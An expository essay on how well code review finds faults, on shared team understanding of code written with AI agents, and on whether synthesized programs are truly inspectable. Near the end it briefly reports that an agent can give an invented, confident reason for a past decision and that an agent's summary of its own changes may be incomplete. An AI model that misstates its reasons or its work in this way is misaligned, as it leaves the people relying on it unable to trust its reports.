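In code review, developers other than the author examine a change, usually before it becomes part of the program. Most teams have dropped the meetings that Fagan prescribed, and reviewers now read changes on their own screens and comment on particular lines. Bacchelli and Bird studied what code review achieves at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 people, surveyed 873 developers and testers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

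Developers most often said they did reviews to find defects, and 44% ranked this reason first. But only 14% of the review comments were about defects. Another 29% suggested improvements, such as making code clearer or removing unused parts, and the next largest group was questions and answers about what a change did and why. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logical errors, mostly simple ones, and five were about security.

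These shares of comments don't give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many faults the code contained. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which leaves out any fault that an author fixed without replying. Still, the interviews are consistent with these figures. One senior developer had seen many reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

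Reviews have benefits besides finding defects. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that they learned from each other's code, found out what the rest of the team was changing, and came up with better solutions. Managers wanted more than one person to know each part of the system. Naur would probably have valued this sharing of knowledge more than finding defects, since it is one way for a team to pass on its theory of the program.

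The developers also said that finding defects required more understanding than any of their other reasons for reviewing. Nearly all (91%) took longer to review files they didn't know, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Bacchelli and Bird therefore advise authors to choose reviewers who already know the code, which isn't possible if only the author knows it.

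### Planted faults

Researchers need code with known faults to measure what reviewers miss. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, or faults an attacker can exploit (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them.

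In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) planted a vulnerability in about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Eighty of their 146 participants got a version that put its input straight into a database command, so someone could type in part of a command and change what the database did. Fifty-two of them (65%) found this textbook vulnerability, called SQL injection. The other 66 got a version that accepted negative numbers, which users could exploit for their own benefit. Only 14 of them (21%) found that vulnerability, although both were caused by a failure to check the input.

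The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 never did. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

Since the same people looked twice, the second look may have helped as much as the warning did. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by dividing 150 new participants into four groups and having each person review the same 160 lines once. The code hashed passwords with MD5 and wrote users' private data to a log when an error occurred. One group got no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security faults. Of those three, one also got a general checklist with 22 items, and another got a checklist with seven items chosen to suit the code.

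| Share who found the fault | No instruction (33 people) | Told to look for security faults (41) | Also had 22-item checklist (35) | Also had 7-item checklist (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data in the log | 3% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| MD5 | 21% | 61% | 57% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that people who looked for security faults were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The share who found the MD5 vulnerability roughly tripled. The share who found the log vulnerability rose much more, but the starting 3% was one person, who worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

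The checklists made no significant difference, even though both had items that pointed to the planted faults. More than half of the people with the shorter list still missed the log. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both faults before reading the checklist. So the instruction probably helps people use what they already know, and a list can't quickly replace that knowledge.

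People who had no instruction often explained that they had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code. One said he would have expected a separate security assessment. These were volunteers reading unfamiliar code for a $5 donation to charity, so people responsible for a real system may well do better, although the volunteers had only 160 lines to read.

### Where the fault is

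In the shop experiment, reviewers were much more likely to find the discount fault if its file came first. Of the 56 people who saw that file first, 34 (61%) found the fault, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw it last. A second fault doubled the shipping charge for British customers on top of the normal increase. Reviewers were slightly more likely to find that one when it came first (52% against 43%), but the difference could easily be chance.

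More than 70% of the participants in *First Come First Served* thought the position of the faults had made no difference to them. The paper also draws on 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub, in which files listed later received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for how many lines had changed. Review tools often list files alphabetically, so a fault may be more likely to go unnoticed in `Vouchers.java` than in `Accounts.java`.

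This is some reason to expect that reviewers miss more in large changes, where more of the code comes late. None of these experiments tested that, because everyone in a given experiment reviewed a change of about the same size. The best evidence is still the Cisco study that led to the limit of 400 lines at a time.

### Years in public view

A March 2012 release of OpenSSL, the encryption library that Debian accidentally crippled in 2006, had a worse flaw. It let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. If someone sent one letter but claimed to have sent 64,000, the reply included whatever was next to that letter in the computer's memory, which could be passwords or secret keys.

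A member of the OpenSSL team had reviewed this code before accepting it, and anyone could read it. But the flaw, later named Heartbleed, went unreported until 2014, when a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. The fix was to check the length. Much of the internet depended on OpenSSL, but only one person was working on it full time.

A flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, lasted much longer. If PHP ran out of its allotted memory at the wrong moment, it could leave data half-finished and later treat it as valid. This could let an attacker run code on someone else's server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The PHP project released fixes for this and a related flaw on October 21, 2026. Mihail Kirov, an engineer who had audited PHP two years earlier,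 writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that the flaws affected every version since 2012.

People had noticed part of the problem long before. According to Calif's *php2shell*, someone reported in 2020 that certain long inputs made PHP run out of memory and fail to clean up its temporary files, but the bug seemed harmless. In 2024 Kirov and four colleagues at the security company Quarkslab spent 57 days on the parts of PHP most exposed to the internet, read this code line by line and found two problems. They could make PHP crash and suspected the consequences could be worse, but they reported only that an attacker could take a website offline.

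Kirov gives two reasons why his team missed the more serious damage. They had tested PHP on a common type of server that shuts the process down after the crash, which hides that damage. They had also looked at how easily someone could cause the crash, when they needed to examine what it left behind. Tolmo sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but Kirov had little to gain by describing what he had missed. The audit found 27 vulnerabilities, and heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that Quarkslab still rated the code positively.

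A PHP developer fixing one of the audit's findings then saw the first signs of the deeper problem. The security team considered several solutions, but each would have broken existing programs, allowed new kinds of crashes, or required changes to many extensions. The work repeatedly stalled because nobody could demonstrate an attack. On August 11, 2026, OpenAI and the security company Calif separately reported that their audits using AI models had shown the danger was real. Calif writes that others had already audited PHP extensively with AI, and that its own audit succeeded by asking questions based on a similar flaw from 2004.

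### Enough eyeballs

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the late 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and developers, people will identify almost every problem quickly and the solution will be obvious to someone. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) describes the reasoning behind this, which is that developers who review code together combine their experience and expertise.

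Heartbleed fits this badly, since it took two years to find, but Raymond's supporters can reply that many people used OpenSSL and very few read it. The solution was also obvious once someone had found the problem. PHP is a harder case for them, because paid experts had read the right lines and seen them fail, and the people who knew PHP best couldn't agree on a solution. Supporters can still say there weren't enough eyeballs, but they can say that about any flaw that lasts, and the saying then doesn't help anyone decide whether enough people have looked.

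These two flaws are famous because they lasted so long, so they can't show how often public review fails. Broader studies disagree about whether review makes code more secure. Thompson and Wagner's study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, cited by Braz and colleagues, concluded that code review reduces security bugs. In Google's Chromium browser project, however, Meneely and colleagues found that files with more reviewers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities. Teams may well assign more reviewers to risky code, so this doesn't mean the reviewers did harm. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten projects, and concludes that reviewers can find common types of vulnerability. This fits the experiments, in which people did best on the textbook fault.

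### Why three reviewers find less than 87.5%

Suppose a program has 100 faults and each reviewer finds half of them. If the reviewers find faults independently, the second will on average find half of the 50 that the first missed, leaving 25. The third will leave 12.5, so the three will find 87.5% of the faults. Each extra reviewer halves what remains, and seven would find more than 99%.

But some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose that half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any easy fault and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each reviewer still finds 50 faults on average, but they are mostly the same ones, so the second reviewer adds only nine.

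| Reviewers | Found if all faults are equally hard | Found if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

Finding 87.5% of these faults would take 14 reviewers. If no reviewer could find any of the hard ones, the total found would stay below 50 however many people looked.

The planted faults varied widely in difficulty. At the rates Braz and colleagues measured in 2021, three reviewers working separately would have a 96% chance of finding the SQL injection but only a 51% chance of finding the negative numbers. At the 2022 rate for reviewers without instructions, three reviewers would have a 9% chance of finding the private data in the log.

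Changing what reviewers look for can therefore work better than adding more reviewers. One reviewer who was told to look for security faults had a 61% chance of finding MD5, and it would take four reviewers without instructions to match that. For the log it would take about 21, but that number is very uncertain because it depends on the one person from the bank.

Even these figures are based on the assumption that reviewers miss things independently, but in practice they often miss things for the same reasons. They may have had similar training, or each may assume that someone else is checking security. Quarkslab's auditors all worked with the server setup that hid the damage. If a tool shows everyone the files in the same order, they will all reach the last file when they are most tired.

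A team can remove some of these shared blind spots fairly easily by having reviewers start with different files, test on different systems or look for different kinds of fault. It may gain less by trying to pick the most careful people. In the shop experiment, 26 people found both faults, and about 24 would be expected to if finding one were unrelated to finding the other. But this evidence covers only two faults in one short review, and the 2021 experiment found that people who reviewed code more often were better at spotting the vulnerability.

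All these detection rates are for accidental faults or imitations of them, and faults that someone has deliberately hidden are harder to find.

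## Who understands code written by a team or a machine?

No one person understands all of a large program. In a field study of 17 large software projects, published in 1988, Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe found that knowledge of the business the software served was thinly spread among the developers. Projects often relied on one or two exceptional designers who could connect the customer's needs to the code. Storey cites the study as early evidence that software depends on understanding spread across many people.

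A project can lose that understanding when people leave. Its truck factor is the number of people whose departure would cripple it, named for the possibility that they might be hit by a truck. In 2016 Guilherme Avelino and colleagues published a way to estimate this number from a project's history. They identify each file's main authors from who created it and who has changed it since. They then remove the author with the most files, and repeat until more than half of the files have no main author left. Suppose Ana is the only main author of four files out of ten, and Ben and Cara of three each. If Ana leaves, four files have no main author. If Ben leaves too, seven have none, so the truck factor is two.

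A study of 133 popular open-source projects estimated each project's truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave before the project was in serious trouble. About two-thirds had a truck factor of one or two. When the researchers asked developers on some of the projects, only about half agreed even partly with the estimate. One reason to doubt such estimates is that they are based on who wrote the code, and authors forget their code while other people learn it by reviewing or repairing it.

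Coding agents make authorship an even worse guide to who understands the code, because the commit history may list the engineer who asked for a change as its author. If three engineers each approve a third of an agent's work and are recorded as its authors, the project will appear to have a truck factor of two, even if none of them has read any of the code.

### When a team understands a program

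Suppose a shop's software keeps the records of deleted customers. Ana knows this, but Ben, who writes the function that emails customers, doesn't. Together they know enough to write the function correctly, but it will still email deleted customers unless Ben thinks to ask or Ana happens to see his change.

Even when somebody understands each part of the code, people also have to know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory, and to notice when they have a question. According to Storey, no individual has to understand everything as long as the team shares enough understanding to coordinate and make changes safely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a gap in one person's knowledge becomes a problem when nobody else on the team can fill it.

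A reasonable test is whether somebody can explain and predict every part of the code that a task touches, including how those parts affect each other, and whether the person doing the task knows to ask them. A team can pass this test for changing a tax rate but fail it for moving to a new database. It can also stop passing when someone leaves, even if the code hasn't changed.

### Storey's three debts

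In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing money. The team saves time at first, but the code is harder to change later. This became known as technical debt. Storey's model adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is a loss of shared understanding among the people who work on a system. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and coding agents could consult.

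The Ariane 5 partners, for example, had little cognitive debt about their three unprotected variables, because they knew why they had left them unprotected. But they had intent debt, because the code didn't record the reason. Storey thinks a team should record its intent when it makes a decision, because recovering that intent later can be impossible. Someone can still reduce technical debt years later by tidying messy code.

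Each debt can add to the others. Newcomers can't form a good mental model of a system if nobody has written down what it is for. They then make poor changes, and the messier code is harder for the next person to understand. Storey expects AI to help with technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, but to make the other two debts grow faster. People who write code themselves, even messy code, build at least part of a mental model of it, but they may accept generated code without building one.

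Storey's main example is a team of students she taught. By the eighth week of term, simple changes were breaking unrelated features and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's diagnosis of one team, and messy code could have produced the same symptoms. It could also produce the signs she suggests looking for, such as reluctance to change the code and slow progress by newcomers.

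Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their present or future work requires. By this definition, a prototype that a team is about to throw away carries no cognitive debt, even if nobody understands it. A system that has run untouched for years can suddenly acquire a lot of debt when someone decides to move it to a new kind of computer. Cognitive debt is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly what future work will require.

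### Finding faults in one's own program

Researchers can more easily test whether people understand code less well when a model has helped them write it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave three small Java tasks to 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. Each person wrote one program without a model and one with a chat model's help, and only read the description of the remaining task. The pairing of tasks and conditions varied from person to person. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests.

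The researchers then planted four faults in each of the two programs a participant had written, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They might add one to a number, swap a plus for a minus, or turn an `else if` into an `if`. The participants had to find the faults without running the code. They hadn't known they would have to do this, so they had no reason to study their programs unusually closely.

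| | Self-written | Written with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault, simple average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault, adjusted estimate | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The adjusted estimates allow for differences between people, tasks and task order, and a few very slow searches affect them less. By these estimates, people took 28% longer per fault in code they had written with the model than in code they had written alone, and about 2.7 times as long in code they had not seen before. The 28% difference was only just statistically significant.

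People saved time overall by using the model. They took an average of about 14 and a half minutes to write a program with it and nearly 25 minutes without it, and then took 30 seconds longer to search for faults. But they also missed an average of 0.8 of the four faults in code written with the model, compared with just under 0.5 in their own code, a difference that measuring only time would not show.

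Some of the advantage came from memory. People said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in programs they had written themselves and 34% of those they found in programs written with the model. Someone who notices a minus sign because she remembers typing a plus hasn't shown that she understands the calculation. Maintainers use this kind of memory too, but it fades.

A model had also written the unseen code, supplied as ready-made solutions, for two of the three tasks. One participant found the unseen code easier than the chat model's code and attributed this to a human author, but a model had written both. Who wrote the code therefore explains little of the large gap between the last two columns. People seem to learn a fair amount about a program by asking for it, judging the result and fitting it in.

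Before searching for faults, 33 participants rated their understanding of both programs from 1 to 5. Eighteen gave the two programs the same rating, 12 rated their self-written program higher, and three rated the other program higher. People who gave higher ratings also found faults faster, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But the group as a whole performed differently on the two programs, even though more than half of the participants had reported no difference in understanding. In interviews after the search, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well, but by then the researchers had told them what the experiment was about.

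Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for later.

The chat model was weak by current standards. It was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, run on the researchers' own hardware with its reasoning mode off, and it failed the grading task on the first attempt in all ten of their trials. People therefore had to repair its code, which probably taught them something. A current agent would need much less help with tasks this small, so its users would have less reason to look at the code. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model's code might also be closer to what developers expect, and so easier to understand. Each task required only one method, and three participants who saw little or no difference at this size expected one in larger programs.

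### Students who used an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. One group used an agent that edits files directly. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so these students had to write the program themselves.

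The students then answered 12 questions about their own websites without looking at the code, apart from any snippets in the questions. They had to recognise which functions their program contained, say what a piece of code was for, and predict how changing the code would affect the page. The students who had used an agent had finished the website faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

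Agent users did worse on recall and purpose, but not clearly worse on predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to what a maintainer needs than remembering which functions exist. The experiment is therefore better evidence that they didn't know what was in their programs than that they couldn't reason about code in front of them. A language model generated the questions, although the researchers checked them.

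Everyone then had 20 minutes to extend their website, for example by adding a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. Agent users did slightly better, if anything, but they had started with more complete websites. Once the researchers adjusted for this, chatbot users did better. The agent users had better code but knew less about it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so a teacher who looked only at the finished websites would not have noticed the gap in knowledge.

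When students used the agent, their finished websites were also a poorer guide to how much they knew. Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built more accurate websites. Novices using the agent did as well as experts, though they still understood their code less well.

Users who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while those who let edits through automatically answered 62%. The groups had only seven and six people, though, and the first group already knew more. Students also understood their code better when the agent had written fewer lines and a smaller share of those lines were comments, which is another reason not to reward agents for comment density.

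Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how well people learn a new tool, which isn't quite the same as understanding a particular program. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solutions. All then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, with the largest gap on debugging. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

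Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted its users into six patterns. Average scores were between 24% and 39% in the three patterns where people mostly handed over the coding or debugging, and between 65% and 86% in the three where they asked for explanations or asked about concepts. The highest average came from people who had the assistant generate code and then worked to understand it. But people chose their own pattern, and with only 26 users across the six patterns, some groups were very small.

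*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial with a different result. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The people who gained most had used it to explain concepts. So assistance doesn't always harm learning, and the results of the experiments with programmers may partly reflect how people behave when they have to finish a task quickly.

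### Two experiments that found no overall difference

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a 3,818-line sports website. With GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, students took half as long on the first part of the task and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. On questions about the existing code they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it. Eight students did worse with Copilot and seven did better, which is about what chance would produce.

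Every student spent half an hour in the code without Copilot before using Copilot on the same code, so one might have expected their scores to rise. Copilot may have cancelled out the benefit of that experience, or half an hour may have been too short to produce one. With only 15 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students a shopping website with more than 240 files. The students had to add user registration, with or without ChatGPT, and then login, without outside help. Oertel and colleagues summarise the overall result as no major difference in comprehension between the groups.

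Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the average combines three kinds of developer. Some understood the system and made the changes themselves. Others understood it and made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out. A third kind, whom they call AI-steered, finished quickly with AI, struggled without it and understood little. This grouping is plausible and resembles the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's study. But the researchers derived the three types from the same data they used to compare them, so the idea needs to be tested on new people.

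The null results may have a simpler explanation. Each feature Qiao's students added needed about 70 or 80 new lines in a program of nearly 4,000, and the questions were about the existing program. Most of the code was therefore unfamiliar to all the students, whoever wrote the new lines. Oertel's and Balepur's participants answered questions about code they had produced themselves, with or without AI, so any effect of how they produced it was more likely to show.

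In all these experiments, people spent minutes or hours with the code and saw each change as it arrived, but the OpenAI team never read most of its agent's code. For most of a large system built that way, Oertel's figures for unseen code are probably a better guide than those for code written with a model. The people in Oertel's experiment, though, had only one short method to search and an exact description of what it should do.

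### Code that teams have stopped reading

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and related tools, mostly at large technology companies, and a survey of another 80. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and were now 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them. At 200 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take 100 hours. Another interviewee described a backlog of changes waiting for review.

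Some had made this choice knowingly. One compared part of the generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode, but felt they had to keep going. Lyu and colleagues use the term comprehension debt for understanding that a team deliberately puts off while the code still works. The students in Storey's class, by contrast, apparently didn't realise what they had lost.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mainly blog posts and articles by programmers. The writers describe colleagues who can't explain code they have just merged, and engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. One says a problem that takes ten minutes to repair when someone understands the system becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody does. These accounts show what programmers worry about, but they can't show how often these problems occur, since people with something to complain about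 are more likely to write a post.

The evidence is also less independent than it looks. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey published a widely read post on cognitive debt, and many of them were responding to her. She also co-authored the review and the study by Alakmeh and colleagues. The experiments by Oertel's, Balepur's and Shen's groups better support her claim that people learn less when a model writes the code. But none of the experiments followed a team over months, which would directly test whether shared understanding erodes.

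### Whether an agent can hold the theory

An agent may be able to explain and repair code that nobody on the team understands. Naur was writing about people, but an agent that answers questions about a program and extends it on request appears to pass at least part of his test for having a theory of the program.

Many programmers already rely on agents, sometimes for code they don't understand themselves. Of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 18 used agents in their daily work. One, with more than 16 years in the industry, hadn't written a line of code by hand in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that when people can't understand code that has a bug, they ask an agent to find and fix the problem, then run regression tests to check that existing features still work. Agents are also available at any hour, and a team can't lose one to an accident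 as it could a programmer.

A third interviewee compared agents to compilers. People once checked the machine code that compilers produced, and most eventually stopped. But a programmer who never looks at machine code can still read the source code that determines what it does. A request in ordinary language specifies much less, and the agent fills the gaps with its own assumptions, which someone who has read only the request doesn't know.

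Storey reports another comparison, with managers, who have always trusted team members to understand things the managers don't. This seems closer, but a manager can go back to the same person next month, and that person may remember the decision. One of the writers Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed points out that a departing engineer's understanding survives in colleagues' memories, notes and messages, whereas an agent's knowledge disappears when the session ends. The next session begins with the code and its documentation, much as Naur's group B did, but group B could also consult group A.

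Group B revealed its lack of understanding by proposing patches that ignored the compiler's existing design. Lyu's interviewees describe agents doing the same thing. One said that an agent tends to add `if` statements to large blocks of code and keep creating helper functions rather than change the existing structure, even when it wrote that structure itself. Another found the same 1,000 lines in two places because the agent hadn't removed the old version. Naur would have expected this from a programmer who lacked the theory of the program. But many human programmers do it too, and the interviews ended in May 2026, before the release of the current models.

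One could test an agent the way group B was tested in Naur's anecdote. The designers of a system unfamiliar to the agent would ask how it would add a difficult extension, then judge whether its proposal used the existing design or worked around it. If agents did as well as members of the original team, it would be hard to insist that only people can have a theory of a program.

Even with a very good result, people who rely on the agent's answers could not check all of them by running the code. They can test a claim that a function returns zero for an empty list by running the function. If the claim is that the list is never empty, they can search for a counterexample, though failing to find one proves little. But to check a claim that someone left three variables unprotected because their values were physically limited, they need a record from the time or a person who was there.

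An agent can produce a reason whether or not it has such a record. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues considers an invented, confident explanation worse than an admission that the agent doesn't know. People also invent reasons and often misremember old decisions, but colleagues who were present can contradict them. If several sessions of the same model give the same account of a decision made outside those sessions, they may be producing the same guess.

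The agent can also change without notice. Lyu and colleagues describe how a supplier's update to a model can alter the way an agent plans and uses tools, for better or worse, even when the team has changed nothing. A company that relies on one supplier's model to understand its software has, in effect, a truck factor of one, because the supplier decides when to change or withdraw the model.

### What written notes can add

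Agents can write notes for later sessions, which removes some of these difficulties. A useful note records what the agent or the team decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. A note written when the decision was made is more reliable than a later reader's guess. Teams already keep such records for human readers, and some now store them alongside the code and update both together.

Notes contain only what somebody thought to write down. One of Lyu's interviewees described having to ask a colleague why the code is the way it is, because developers pass on some knowledge by word of mouth, and said that the model "has no way to ask". Teams can tell an agent to stop and consult a person when it reaches such a gap, but this works only if that person still knows the answer. Of the practitioners who rated this approach, 83.5% considered it effective. An agent's summary of its own work may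 also be incomplete, and Balepur and colleagues call for research on ensuring that these summaries faithfully describe every change.

It is less clear whether notes or explanations from an agent give people the theory. The best performers in Shen and Tamkin's study had used explanations to understand generated code. But in Balepur's experiment, the agent summarised its changes for all its users, and they still scored lower than the chatbot group. The six students who asked it to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions, about the same as those who pasted in the requirements. These groups are far too small to settle anything, but the results suggest that people can receive an explanation without learning from it. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can hide a team's cognitive debt by making the team appear to understand a system.

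Some programmers propose not trying to understand any particular version of the code. They would keep the specifications and tests and have an agent write the program again when it needs to change. Of the practitioners who rated this idea, 67.1% thought it effective, compared with 53.9% for handing maintenance back to AI, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey. Naur also favoured replacing a dead program with a new one, but he wanted people to write it so that they would acquire a theory of it.

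Others would require the person submitting a change to explain it first, including how it might fail and why they chose that approach. In one proposal, the agent questions developers about the code it wrote and blocks the change until they can answer. Requiring an explanation tests what a person knows, which readability scores and notes can't do, and keeps the code from growing faster than people can learn it.

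## Is a large AI system inspectable because it is made of code?

Most current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every weight and still have no idea what the network has learned. Some researchers would therefore like AI systems to learn by writing programs, which people could read. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

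1. A synthesized program is symbolic, meaning that it consists of defined operations such as "add" and "if".
2. A person can read each step of such a program.
3. People can understand what they can read.
4. People can audit what they understand.
5. Therefore, people can audit a synthesized program.

Researchers usually give a shorter version of the argument that a system is inspectable because it is made of code. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes programs as "richly human-interpretable" by design. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes its programs for driving a simulated race car as "compact and human-readable by construction", but adds that experiments can't easily demonstrate interpretability. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, contrasts the logical, verifiable structure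 of programs with black-box networks.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, noted that nobody had systematically tested claims that policies, which are programs that choose what to do next, are interpretable. Researchers usually printed a program and called it interpretable. The paper also points out that a neural network is a program, written in a language for adding layers and nodes, so being a program can't be enough to make something interpretable.

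Even one line can show the difficulty. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents policies that choose between rules for ordering jobs. One of them contains this condition:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0: use MWR
```

MWR gives priority to the job with the most work left. AO is high when many operations are available, and ST is high when operations vary a lot in length. If AO and ST are both 0.5 and the other three features are 0, the sum is 0.68, so the policy uses MWR. If ST rises to 0.9, the sum falls to −0.056, so the policy doesn't use MWR. Anyone can do this arithmetic without knowing what JD stands for or why its weight is −0.84.

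Premise 3 may hold for a program this small, since a reader can look up five abbreviations. It becomes much less plausible as programs grow, because being able to read each step doesn't mean that any person has read all the steps and knows how they work together. Premise 4 is doubtful for programs of any size, since reviewers miss faults in code they understand.

### Following the whole, the parts or the learning

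Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the method used to train it, for example well enough to prove that the method always reaches a single solution.

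A program can have any of these without the others, and length affects them differently:

| | 20-line program | Million-line program |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Usually, unless it repeats its steps too many times | No, though a person may be able to follow one short run |
| Decomposable | Yes, if the reader knows what its inputs and names refer to | Perhaps, one part at a time |
| Algorithmic transparency | Depends on the method that produced it | Depends on the method that produced it |

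Lipton notes that the size of a model can grow much faster than the work needed to get one answer from it. For example, a decision tree reaches each answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If each answer takes 20 questions, the tree can contain 1,048,575 different questions. At 200 questions an hour, someone could check one answer in six minutes but would need more than 5,000 hours to read the whole tree. An auditor who has followed a few answers has confirmed premise 2 and may feel that she understands the tree, but she has seen almost none of it.

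Lipton concludes that rule-based systems and decision trees aren't intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable models therefore keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested people's understanding with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed. Its results are evidence of how well people understand single formulas only.

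Decomposability looks more promising for large systems, since nobody has to take in everything at once, but it depends heavily on names. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* gives the example of a small diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. The essay argues that models of this kind are not inherently more interpretable than neural networks, even though the diagram looks very easy to interpret. If someone replaced the labels with `x1` to `x5`, the diagram would support all the same calculations, but a reader would learn nothing from it about pavements.

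With program search, algorithmic transparency is the easiest kind of transparency to achieve and probably the least useful to an auditor. A person can understand a search method completely and know nothing about a program it has found. *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence would grow more complicated as it learned, until it looked like noise. The essay is presented as intuitive speculation, but a commenter gives a more concrete version of the argument, asking whether the source code of such a system would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. Code that did would also have to contain a vast number of similar facts, which would make it inscrutable. Otherwise, the code would be a learning algorithm and the knowledge would be stored elsewhere.

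This may be too pessimistic about facts. An encyclopedia holds a vast number of them, but people use it easily because they can read one entry without worrying that it changes another. Rules that act on each other's results are harder to understand one at a time.

### XCON

XCON, originally called R1, was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to work out which parts a computer order needed and how to fit them together. Each rule had a condition and an action, so a person could read it as an "if ... then" sentence. In 1980 it had 772 rules.

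*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. People could still read its rules, but they were losing their understanding of the whole system.

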